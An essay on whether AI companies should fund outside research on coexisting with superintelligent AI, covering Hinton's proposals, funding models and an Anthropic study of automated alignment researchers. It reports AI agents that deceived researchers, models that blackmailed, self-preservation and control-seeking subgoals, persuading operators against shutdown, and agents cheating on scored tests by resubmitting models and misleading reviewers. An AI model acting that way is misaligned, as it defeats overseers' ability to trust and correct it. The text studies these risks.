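# Should AI companies pay for outside research on living with superintelligent AI?

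## What the proposal asks and what counts as coexistence research

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. In January 2026 the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked him a chatbot-written question about the most irreversible mistake humanity could make in the next five years. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he answered that the biggest mistake would be "not to do enough research on how we can coexist peacefully with intelligent beings" that people had created and that were smarter than themselves.

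The proposal adds to this complaint a claim that AI companies should pay for such research, which Hinton did not make in his answer. NDTV's *'Makes Me Very Sad'* paraphrased him as warning against a failure to invest in research, but he was talking about how much research people do and did not say who should pay for it. He has come closer to discussing funding on other occasions. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he put the chance that AI wipes people out at 10 to 20 percent, called this a gut estimate, and based his hope on enough smart people doing "enough research with enough resources". He has also said that AI companies should give safety research "like a third" of their computing power, as CBS News reported in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*.

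Superintelligent AI means an AI system much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. On *Newsnight*, Hinton guessed that it would arrive in about ten years and said that almost all experts expect it within twenty. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* cites a dissenter, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute, who thinks physical limits may slow the building of computing infrastructure before it could support such a system. Developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Coexistence research is research on how people could live safely with superintelligent AI, including work on laws and social arrangements as well as on the machines.

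### What Hinton means by coexistence

Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but he told the One Decision podcast that he saw no chance of anyone stopping AI. He said the only hope was to work out how to make a superintelligent AI benevolent. On this view, people must prepare for coexistence if prohibition fails.

An AI could cause the harm Hinton describes without malice. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that getting rid of people would achieve this. A really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. But it could understand that intention without caring about it, and Hinton says that present systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they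 have been given. He also expects any capable system to arrive at two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, because both help with almost any other goal.

Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that keeping superintelligent systems obedient, as many in the industry hope to do, would not work because a much smarter system would find ways around its restraints. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton said such a system could manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. The only case Hinton knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, who cares because of instinct and social pressure. He therefore proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI models so that they would still care about people after overtaking them.

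A superintelligent system could rewrite itself and drop the instinct, but Hinton argues that most would not want to, for the same reason that a mother would not choose to stop caring whether her child lives. He added in a 2026 talk in Toronto, according to BetaKit, that only AIs with this instinct would protect people from rogue ones.

Hinton said in Las Vegas that it was not clear to him how to do this technically, and in Toronto he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) states that researchers in general have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligent system would consistently put human safety first. One company, Zenodelic.ai, claims to have found a method. Its press release, *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026), announces a design in which human welfare takes priority over the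 system's own continuity. The release describes the design as ready for testing on an Anthropic model but reports no results from such a test, so the design is best treated as another proposal.

Hinton himself raises a further difficulty. Evolution gave mothers their instincts, but he thinks AI is under the opposite pressure. At a New York conference in 2026, he compared the race between developers to the competition between warring bands that made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others. He expects the race to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us". *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him saying that people could still make systems that care, but that "nobody's putting much effort into that", though he gave no figures for this.

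Fei-Fei Li, another pioneer of the field and the chief executive of the AI company World Labs, told CNN the day after the Las Vegas speech that Hinton's was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and she said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to. Her objection is more about what coexistence should aim for than how to achieve it, since a baby with a devoted mother may be safe but decides very little. Hinton seems to concede part of this. He told *The Atlantic* in September 2026 that a system so much smarter than people would often take control to get things done, even if it were very benevolent. But Li speaks of AI as a powerful tool, and it is not clear that a system far more intelligent than its users would remain one just because they wanted it to.

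Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the AI company Softmax, favours another approach, collaborative relationships between people and AI rather than attempts to instil human values. These disagreements matter for funding because a programme on Hinton's lines would study how to make care last, while one on Li's lines would study how people keep control of decisions. Whoever chooses between them therefore decides part of what coexistence will mean.

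The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denies that developers are creating beings. He wrote that language models are "interactive fiction" that developers train to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg concludes that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. That conclusion seems too strong, because the carbon dioxide example needs only a system that pursues a goal competently, and such a system could harm people whether or not it has experiences. Marcus's point is a stronger objection to the phrase "maternal instincts", because a system without inner states could at best behave as though it cared.

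### Five kinds of research

In his Nobel interview (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*), Hinton asked for "a lot of basic research now" on whether people can stay in control of things more intelligent than themselves. His request is broader than the maternal proposal. This research falls into roughly five kinds, which overlap somewhat, and a hypothetical project illustrates each.

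Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Hinton has suggested that training data affects this, and asked whether anyone would teach a child to read on the diaries of serial killers. A laboratory could test the suggestion by training two copies of a small model, one on ordinary text and one on text with most approving accounts of cruelty removed. The researchers would then give both copies tasks in which the quickest solution harms a bystander. If the second copy harmed fewer bystanders, they would train both hard on an unrelated goal and repeat the test, because a difference that disappeared after this further training would be of little use against the danger Hinton describes.

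Control researchers assume that alignment may have failed and study how to get useful work from a system that nobody can trust. For example, a team might instruct a strong model to write software and hide a flaw in some of the programs. A weaker but more trustworthy model reads every program and sends the most suspicious ones to a human reviewer. The team counts how many flaws get through for each hour of the reviewer's time. Untrustworthy AI is already a practical concern. Hinton points to the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked out how to collaborate and deceived human researchers about what they were doing.

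Interpretability is the study of the numerical activity inside a model that produces its answers. Researchers could look for a pattern of activity that appears when a model deals with a person in distress, weaken it, and see whether the model's advice becomes careless. If nothing changed, the pattern would not explain the model's considerate behaviour. The Zenodelic release describes a similar Anthropic paper from April 2026, which found patterns for emotions in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they help to cause misbehaviour such as blackmail. The release also declares the case that AI systems use emotional processing "closed", but a result on one model cannot support such a broad claim.

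Human and social research studies the people who would live with superintelligent AI. Hinton argued on *Newsnight* that switching off a superintelligent system would fail because the system could talk its operator out of it. A psychologist could firmly instruct a hundred volunteers to shut down a chatbot at a set time, let the chatbot argue against it, and record how many volunteers delay. A second trial would show whether requiring two people to agree to any delay helps. Research on unemployment also belongs here, since Hinton fears what would follow if AI replaced very large numbers of workers.

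Research on institutions concerns the laws, agencies and treaties that would govern such systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *'We're creating alien beings'* that in October 2026 Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global AI containment body. Someone would have to work out what that body's inspectors could see. Hinton believes that the United States and China will cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, much as the Americans and Soviets did to prevent nuclear war. A research team could test that belief by designing an inspection scheme and asking former officials from both countries which parts their governments would refuse.

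Funding alone is not enough for some of this research. Much of the alignment and interpretability work on the strongest models also requires model access, meaning permission to study a developer's model. This access can range from ordinary use to examining the model's internal workings and training data. If a company keeps a model's internals private, only that company can grant access to them. But the shutdown study could use any persuasive chatbot, and the inspection scheme might need no model at all.

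### Who pays, who works, who chooses and who publishes

In-house research is done by a developer's own employees. Outside research is done by people whom no developer employs, whoever pays for it. The terms specify only who does the work, though people in the debate often treat them as if they also specified who pays, who chooses the questions and who controls publication.

Suppose a developer gives a university laboratory $2 million for the shutdown study. Under one contract, a panel of scientists with no tie to the developer picks the study from open applications. The developer sees the draft thirty days before publication and may ask the laboratory to remove details that would help an attacker, but it cannot stop the paper. Under another contract, the developer writes the question and limits it to customer-service chatbots, leaving out the more capable agents it is about to sell. The laboratory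 needs the developer's written consent to publish. In both cases the developer is funding outside research, with the same sum, laboratory and volunteers.

If 30 of the 100 volunteers delay the shutdown, every developer and government can read that result under the first contract, whereas under the second the developer can keep it private and outsiders may never learn that the study took place. Published safety findings are a public good, meaning that they benefit others whether or not those others helped pay for them, so under the first contract the developer pays for something its rivals can use.

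Independence means freedom to choose questions, publish results and criticise the funder without losing money or access. An outside laboratory under the second contract has little independence, and an employee with a firm right to publish might have more. But employment can also discourage people from speaking freely. Hinton told TMTPost, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire from Google at 75 but timed his departure so that he could speak freely about the risks. He also told Fortune that, for the companies' owners, short-term profits drive research. If he is right, a company's influence may do the most harm when somebody chooses the questions, before there are any results to suppress.

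### Research and oversight

Oversight means testing, auditing or investigating a developer in order to judge its conduct or its models. It can use the same methods as research. The psychologist is doing research if she runs the shutdown study to learn how persuasion works, but she is doing oversight if a regulator has her run it on an unreleased model and will block the release if too many volunteers give way. A research funder may hope for a certain answer, but other laboratories can repeat the experiment and correct the result later. In oversight, a company that pays the examiner is paying for a judgement on itself, and the release of a product often depends on that judgement.

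Hinton asks for both research and oversight. His *Newsnight* answer was about research. In September 2026 he was talking about oversight when he said that the developers' support for slowing down was better than nothing but not good enough, and that government must have independent evaluators to test models. He told *The Atlantic* that lawmakers had responded to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell. An argument for letting developers pay for research does not automatically apply to oversight.

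There are three competing positions on who should fund this research. The first is that developers should pay for outside research, either through direct grants or through an arm's-length fund, whose donors do not choose the projects or control publication. The second is that developers should do the research in-house, where the models, the computing power and many of the specialists already are. The third is that neither research nor oversight should depend on developers' money, so governments and charitable foundations would have to provide the funding. A levy, a compulsory payment by every firm in an industry under a set rule, is hard to place among these because the money would come from developers, but no developer could withhold it after an unwelcome finding. It might therefore be acceptable both to people who want the companies to pay and to people who do not want researchers to need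 the companies' goodwill.

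## The case for companies paying for research they do not do themselves

Developers have reason to pay for this research because they create the risk and have the money. There is also reason for outsiders to do the work, because they will take up questions that fit no company's plans and their findings may persuade people who would doubt a developer's own. The case for developers funding outside research needs both sets of reasons, since a developer could meet its obligation by spending the money in its own laboratories, and a government could pay the outsiders.

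### Why developers should pay

Many of the people an AI system could harm never bought it or agreed to its release. Economists call harm to such people an externality, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many of AI's potential harms to pollution and tobacco for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that makes intimate images of people without their consent. The victims, not the company, suffer the psychological and social harm, so the company may have too little reason to fund research that would prevent it.

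Experts also place much of the responsibility for AI risks on developers. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a panel gave specialised AI developers "primary" responsibility for risks from weapons and cyberattacks and from many AI agents acting together, and "high" responsibility for fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy.

But a company that pays for research has less reason to avoid harm than one that pays for the harm it causes. A factory that pays for every tonne of smoke saves money by producing less smoke. A developer that gives $10 million to a university pays the same whether its next model is safe or dangerous, so the gift gives it no reason to make the model safer. Legal liability is more like the charge on smoke. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies should be responsible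 for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. Yet courts usually act after the damage, when someone can show who caused it, and nobody could sue after the disaster that Hinton fears.

This is a good reason to make developers pay something in advance. It does not show that research is the best use of the money, since stronger safeguards or a later release might reduce the risk more. It also does not settle how much they should pay, because nobody can measure the expected damage the way they can measure pollution. Paying for research would not entitle a developer to release a dangerous model.

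AI companies can also afford to pay. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will absorb more than $7 trillion over five years, and *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP News, 2026) puts the value of the OpenAI nonprofit's stake in the company at $130 billion. Research grants of a few million dollars would be a small expense for the industry. Wealth alone is a weak reason for AI companies to pay, because other rich industries could afford the same grants. It matters more once a developer has some responsibility for the risk, because the developer cannot then object that paying would ruin it.

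Computing power is harder to spare than cash. A developer's chips can serve customers, develop stronger models or run safety experiments. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a developer that starts with 50 percent of its computing in capability research, which is work on stronger models, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months of very rapid progress. In the model, raising the safety share to about 15 percent by moving computing away from serving customers lowers that chance to 58 percent, or to 51 percent if the developer does most of the extra safety work early. Either way, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in the period.

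These percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts, but the trade-off behind them is real. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply, and a company in that position gives up sales or slows its own progress whenever it reserves chips for safety. An outside laboratory is therefore cheap for a developer to support if it needs only salaries, but if it needs long experiments on the developer's chips, it competes with paying customers for them.

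### Why outsiders should do the work

On 19 February 2026, OpenAI announced a grant to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said that developers are uniquely placed to do work that needs the strongest models and a great deal of computing, but that they have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. It wanted independent teams to explore theoretical and speculative ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans. The fund's subjects include game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, in which universities probably have far more specialists than any AI company.

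OpenAI's other reason was that its current methods might fail. Fundamental breakthroughs could change the problem of alignment, and the dominant methods might stop working as systems become more capable, so the company wanted some outside work to be "uncorrelated" with its own. If two methods each have a 50% chance of failing, both will fail half the time if they depend on the same doubtful assumption, but only a quarter of the time if their failures are independent. Paying a university to repeat what a developer already does would give little of this protection.

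The Alignment Research Center is an example of such a hedge. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Wiblin describes its work as a theoretical backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail completely. Paul Christiano leads the center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so outside researchers can still have close ties to a developer.

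There is also some evidence that companies leave gaps. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted leading companies' published safety research by topic. It counted nine papers on safety evaluations, three on honest AI and two on safety by design, but none on multi-agent safety, which deals with the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. Two years later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out how to collaborate. The count is old, and companies may have studied the subject without publishing anything. Even so, the leading companies had published nothing on a topic that mattered to the whole industry. The paper suggested funding research that makes different "bets" from the companies' own.

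The best reason for a developer to want outside research may be that people would believe outsiders more readily than they believe the developer. OpenAI did not make this argument for its grant, nor did it present the grant as something it owed for creating a risk. A developer has an obvious interest in saying its model is safe, and outsiders often cannot check. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that companies have an incentive to under-invest in safety if consumers cannot find out how safe a product is.

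Even basic facts are hard to settle. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* describes a request to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for figures on their staff. The companies declined, so the columnist asked the research firm Glass.ai to estimate them from public profiles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but offered no figures of their own. Anthropic said safety work was part of all its key teams, which may well be true, but readers cannot tell how much that would change the count.

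An outside group with access to the staff records could settle the matter, and its answer would be more credible than the companies' denials, though company funding could make it less so. Mills reports that independent safety groups already face a trust gap, partly because some evaluators have close ties to the industry and the field shares a pool of funders. Paying for outside research does not ensure that the public will believe the money had no effect on the findings.

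### A project that no firm would fund alone

Suppose four developers could all use a new method for detecting deception in AI models. The method would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $75 million to each firm, or $300 million in total. A firm that paid for the project alone would lose $25 million, so no firm would do it. If the four split the cost equally, each would pay $25 million and have a net gain of $50 million.

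*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the safety of AI systems as a public good and warns that developers have an incentive to free-ride, taking the benefit without helping to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two reasons to expect this in safety research: much of the cost comes before there is any result, and the result is mostly knowledge, which other firms can benefit from more easily than they can from a machine or a building. The paper concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply.

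If one of the four firms refuses, the other three can still each pay 33.3 and gain 41.7. The firm that refused pays nothing and gains 75, which is 25 more than if it had paid its share.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Gain to each payer | Gain to each firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 50 | – |
| 3 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 75 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | −25 | 75 |

Each of the remaining three firms also has a reason to leave, since leaving would raise its gain from 41.7 to 75 as long as the other two carry on. The departures stop at two firms, because if either of them left, the project would end and each would lose its gain of 25. So a refusal need not end the research. But every firm would like to be one of the two that pay nothing, and the project may never begin while all four wait for somebody else. The three willing firms could threaten to cancel it unless the fourth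 contributes. The fourth has little reason to believe them, since each would lose its gain of 41.7 by cancelling.

The example understates a firm's incentive to refuse because it leaves out competition. A firm that refuses to pay can spend the money it saved on a stronger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. The example also leaves out the public. If another project also cost 100 but was worth only 20 to each firm, the four would gain only 80 in total, so no voluntary agreement based on their own gains would fund it, even if it was worth 1,000 to everyone else.

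Companies also have incentives to contribute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies adopt safety methods that others publish and imitate their responsible practices. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. In the example, a firm would willingly pay its 25 if a better reputation brought it recruits and customers worth more than 25.

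Amodei has a stake in this account, and his evidence is his own experience of hiring. thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts people. Amodei does not rely on reputation alone. He also asks for legislation, and in a passage thezvi quotes, he writes that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution".

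Fear of disaster could also restrain a firm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms whose business would end permanently in an AI disaster, which becomes possible once their systems' capabilities exceed a safe level. If the firms are equally advanced, both pause when their systems are slightly past that level, but they race when their systems are far past it. The model assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate that neither firm can speed up, so it can help predict whether firms would wait for safety research, but not who would pay for it.

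Some safety research needs no agreement between firms, because it makes products better. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, and Wiblin calls the technique key to making ChatGPT possible. If the deception detector also made one firm's model more useful to customers, its value to that firm might rise from 75 to 110. The firm would then pay the full cost of 100 itself, and its rivals could use the published method for free. A grant for such work would mostly replace money the company would have spent anyway.

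The market can still supply too little safety work of this kind. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Grants to outsiders are likely to add most where no company expects any return. Research on how governments could inspect one another's AI systems is a plausible example, because it would not improve any product.

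When funding is voluntary, a company can refuse to contribute and still read whatever the researchers publish. OpenAI's grant places no obligation on its rivals, although other industry backers did contribute to The Alignment Project. A fund that depends on goodwill could shrink when competition is fiercest, which may also be when people most need the research.

### Hinton's compulsory share and the one-third proposal

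A rule could require every company to pay. BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* summarises a 2024 television interview in which Hinton said he thought companies should spend 20 to 30 percent of their computing on studying how AI might escape human control. He doubted that individual companies would choose safety over profit, and said that if one left the race, the others would keep going. But he was "not sure they would object if all of them had to do it", because it would be equally difficult for all of them.

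The four-firm example supports him. A rule that takes 25 from every firm leaves each with a gain of 50, so a firm could sensibly vote for a payment it would never make alone. The same reasoning would apply to a levy paid in money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests another form of compulsion. If developers had to buy insurance from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, they would in effect have to join a shared safety research venture.

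A compulsory share may not be equally difficult for every developer. One with a long lead could give up a third of its computing and stay ahead, while one in a close race might lose its place to a competitor in a country without the rule. Hinton again answers that governments will cooperate to prevent an AI takeover. His proposal also lets companies choose the work. It would deal with companies that refuse to contribute, but they could meet the whole requirement in their own laboratories and fund no outside research.

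Hinton had already made a similar request with Bengio and other colleagues in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper called on "major tech companies and public funders" to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and argued that training bigger models would not by itself solve the problems it listed.

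Bengio and colleagues wanted the money to support two kinds of work. The first would make AI systems reliably safe, for example through interpretability and ways of supervising systems that can produce false but convincing answers. The second would help people govern AI and limit the damage if safety measures failed, with tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse. They conceded that nobody knew whether technical work could solve the underlying problems in time. They justified the fraction by saying that safety funding should be comparable to capabilities funding, so it reflects priorities rather than an estimate of what the research would cost.

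This request is for a third of a budget, whereas Hinton's remark was about a third of a company's computing. A developer could reach the budget target partly by hiring safety researchers, but it could reach the computing target only by taking chips from other uses or buying more. Bengio and colleagues addressed governments as well as companies, and they did not say that outsiders should do the research.

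No developer appears to have adopted the one-third share. The nearest public commitment is OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which Gan describes as devoting 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years. The pledged amount does not grow as the company acquires more computing. A company that had 100 units when it made such a pledge and later had 1,000 could honour it with 20 units, or 2 percent of the new total.

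Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety. Gan notes that the estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach a third, though shares of research computing and of a research budget are only roughly comparable. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but gives no number. Glass.ai's disputed count puts safety staff at about 3 percent of employees across the four companies.

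Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new safety monitoring uses about 20 percent extra computing, a figure OpenAI gave in August 2026. This does not count towards the target because monitoring, though it may prevent accidents, is not research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and independent auditors, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of computing for safety research.

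A government that wanted to impose a one-third share would have to define safety research, and the companies would have good reason to prefer a broad definition, because they could then fill much of the quota with product reliability work they would have done anyway. Gan finds that this overlap between safety and capability work matters a great deal. In one version of the model, a regulator that has to fix the shares in advance can end up with a risk of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator would. The gap disappears if the regulator learns whether safety work also advances capability, but it does not shrink at all if the regulator instead learns whether safety research is unproductive.

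Requiring companies to spend part of the share on outside research would make relabelling harder. A developer can call an existing product team a safety team without reassigning anyone, but a payment to a university has to appear in both the developer's accounts and the university's.

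## The case for in-house research, and what it has covered

Supporters of in-house research argue that a developer's advantages outweigh anything an outside laboratory could offer. A developer has its newest models before anyone else, along with their internal workings, their training records and enough computing power to train more. It also decides which safety methods go into the next model. A payment to a university is easy to trace, but it funds researchers who have less access to the models.

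### Access, computing and use

Suppose a released model deceives its users. The developer's employees can search saved versions of the model to find when in training the deception first appeared, look up the data the model was learning from then, and train a copy without that data. An outsider who can only use the finished product can show that it deceives people, but can do little more than guess why. The developer might give the outsider access to its records, but it would set the terms.

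A safety method also protects nobody until the people who train a model use it. They may well reject one that doubles the cost of training or makes the product worse, and researchers who work beside them hear such objections early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took a similar view in May 2024, when they called for "a very tight feedback loop". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that they put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later, stronger models safe.

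Access helps less with some questions than others. Geoffrey Irving was a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, and has since co-founded the nonprofit Resolution. In a June 2026 interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said the leading companies have broadly the same plan, which is to train models to have a good character, get them to help supervise themselves as they become stronger, and watch them closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work. But all the companies' evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent, and he expects an abrupt change once models surpass the people supervising them.

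His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022 that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions politely but would write horribly racist poems. Irving learned this by training models inside a company, which counts in favour of in-house research. But it also suggests that good behaviour in today's models may not carry over to a very different system. A developer's newest model is a better stand-in for superintelligent AI than an older one, but still an imperfect one. Resolution plans to rely on mathematics and small experiments, which need the newest models much less.

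### What Anthropic's automated researchers did

A study from Anthropic lets readers judge how much in-house research depends on access. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents powered by the model Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of AI models, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a disguised harmful request.

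For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt trained the model for about thirty minutes on one high-end chip, and a separate program then scored the result. The five could build on one another's results.

The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method had closed. A method that raised a model from 40 percent to 70 percent on a test had closed half the gap and scored 0.5. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests for each fault by taking the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one test and neglecting the rest. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a zero on any test would make the overall score zero.

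The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For each fault, the researchers kept one more test hidden from the agents.

According to Anthropic's summary, the winning methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the original model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers chose for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

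Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while proposals from six human researchers closed an average of 20 percent. But Anthropic also says that Claude's best method performed 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

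The people also had a harder task, because they each submitted an idea without ever seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, and that taking the maximum of many noisy scores biases the agents' figure upwards. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general ability, which a second attempt might have fixed. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading companies might have had stronger ideas. They conclude only that agents can find promising methods at a scale people cannot match, and that people can then refine them.

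A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, since the figure covers only the cheating the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

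The most important limit is that all ten faults were ones that existing tests or automated audits could measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, argues that alignment research also includes important tasks that are hard to define and check. Automated research on those tasks could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, and a developer might release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research. They also did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, which is the kind of pressure under which it matters most that care for people lasts.

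Most of this work did not need to be done by an AI developer. The small models were open, the tests were public, and each attempt used one chip for half an hour. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours would have cost about $960, plus the chips. A university could afford that, and Anthropic has released the software so that others can repeat the work. One of the three authors, Jiaxin Wen, is at the University of California, Berkeley.

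One experiment did need Anthropic's access, because it used an unreleased early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of the company's alignment training. The researchers asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct all ten faults together. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent on an automated audit, against 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic claims that the method was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, a comparison that only Anthropic can make because it depends on the company's own training records.

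That claim is easy to overrate because Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65 percent, and the audit covered only ten faults. Anthropic's normal training presumably has to address many more. Even so, the experiment tests whether a weaker AI can correct a stronger one, which is close to the problem of supervising a superintelligent system. A developer is the natural place to run such a test.

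The agents also relied heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published technique. When the researchers removed the literature survey in a separate sycophancy trial, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. They ran each version only once, so the result is only suggestive. But if in-house researchers depend on papers that other people publish, every developer loses something when the others stop publishing.

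### How much safety work developers do

A company with the best means to do the research may still do little of it. Hinton told a conference in Geneva in April 2026 that "maybe one percent" of work on AI was going into making it safer, and called this crazy, according to Malay Mail (2026). His guess covered all work on AI, not only work by developers, and he did not define safety. The figure is consistent with the 1 to 3 percent in the paper he wrote with Bengio, though the paper measured a share of publications.

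*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), by Lennart Finke, examined how much of three developers' research was about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and Finke counted it as safety if that probability rounded up to one. The safety share was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke most, because the company has a reputation for caution.

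The result may reflect what companies post on their websites more than what they research. One reader of the cross-posted version pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many of its safety papers. Another noted that DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. That reader mainly objected that developers publish little of the work that makes their best models stronger. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. If it publishes papers on all the safety projects and only 10 of the capability projects, safety will make up half of its publications but a tenth of its research. Finke agreed to add the missing blog in a second version. He doubted that developers withhold so much, because he would have expected their successful results to appear after about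 six months. But he had himself described the count as an accurate measurement of something only doubtfully connected to the real question.

A third way to measure in-house safety research is to count the people doing it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (March 2026) wrote that the people working on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". This is consistent with Glass.ai's disputed count of 373 full-time safety staff at four companies. That count would miss an engineer who spends two days a week on safety, and it would include someone with a safety title who mostly improves the product.

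| Measure | What it counts | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's guess | All work on AI | "Making it safer", not defined further | Maybe 1% |
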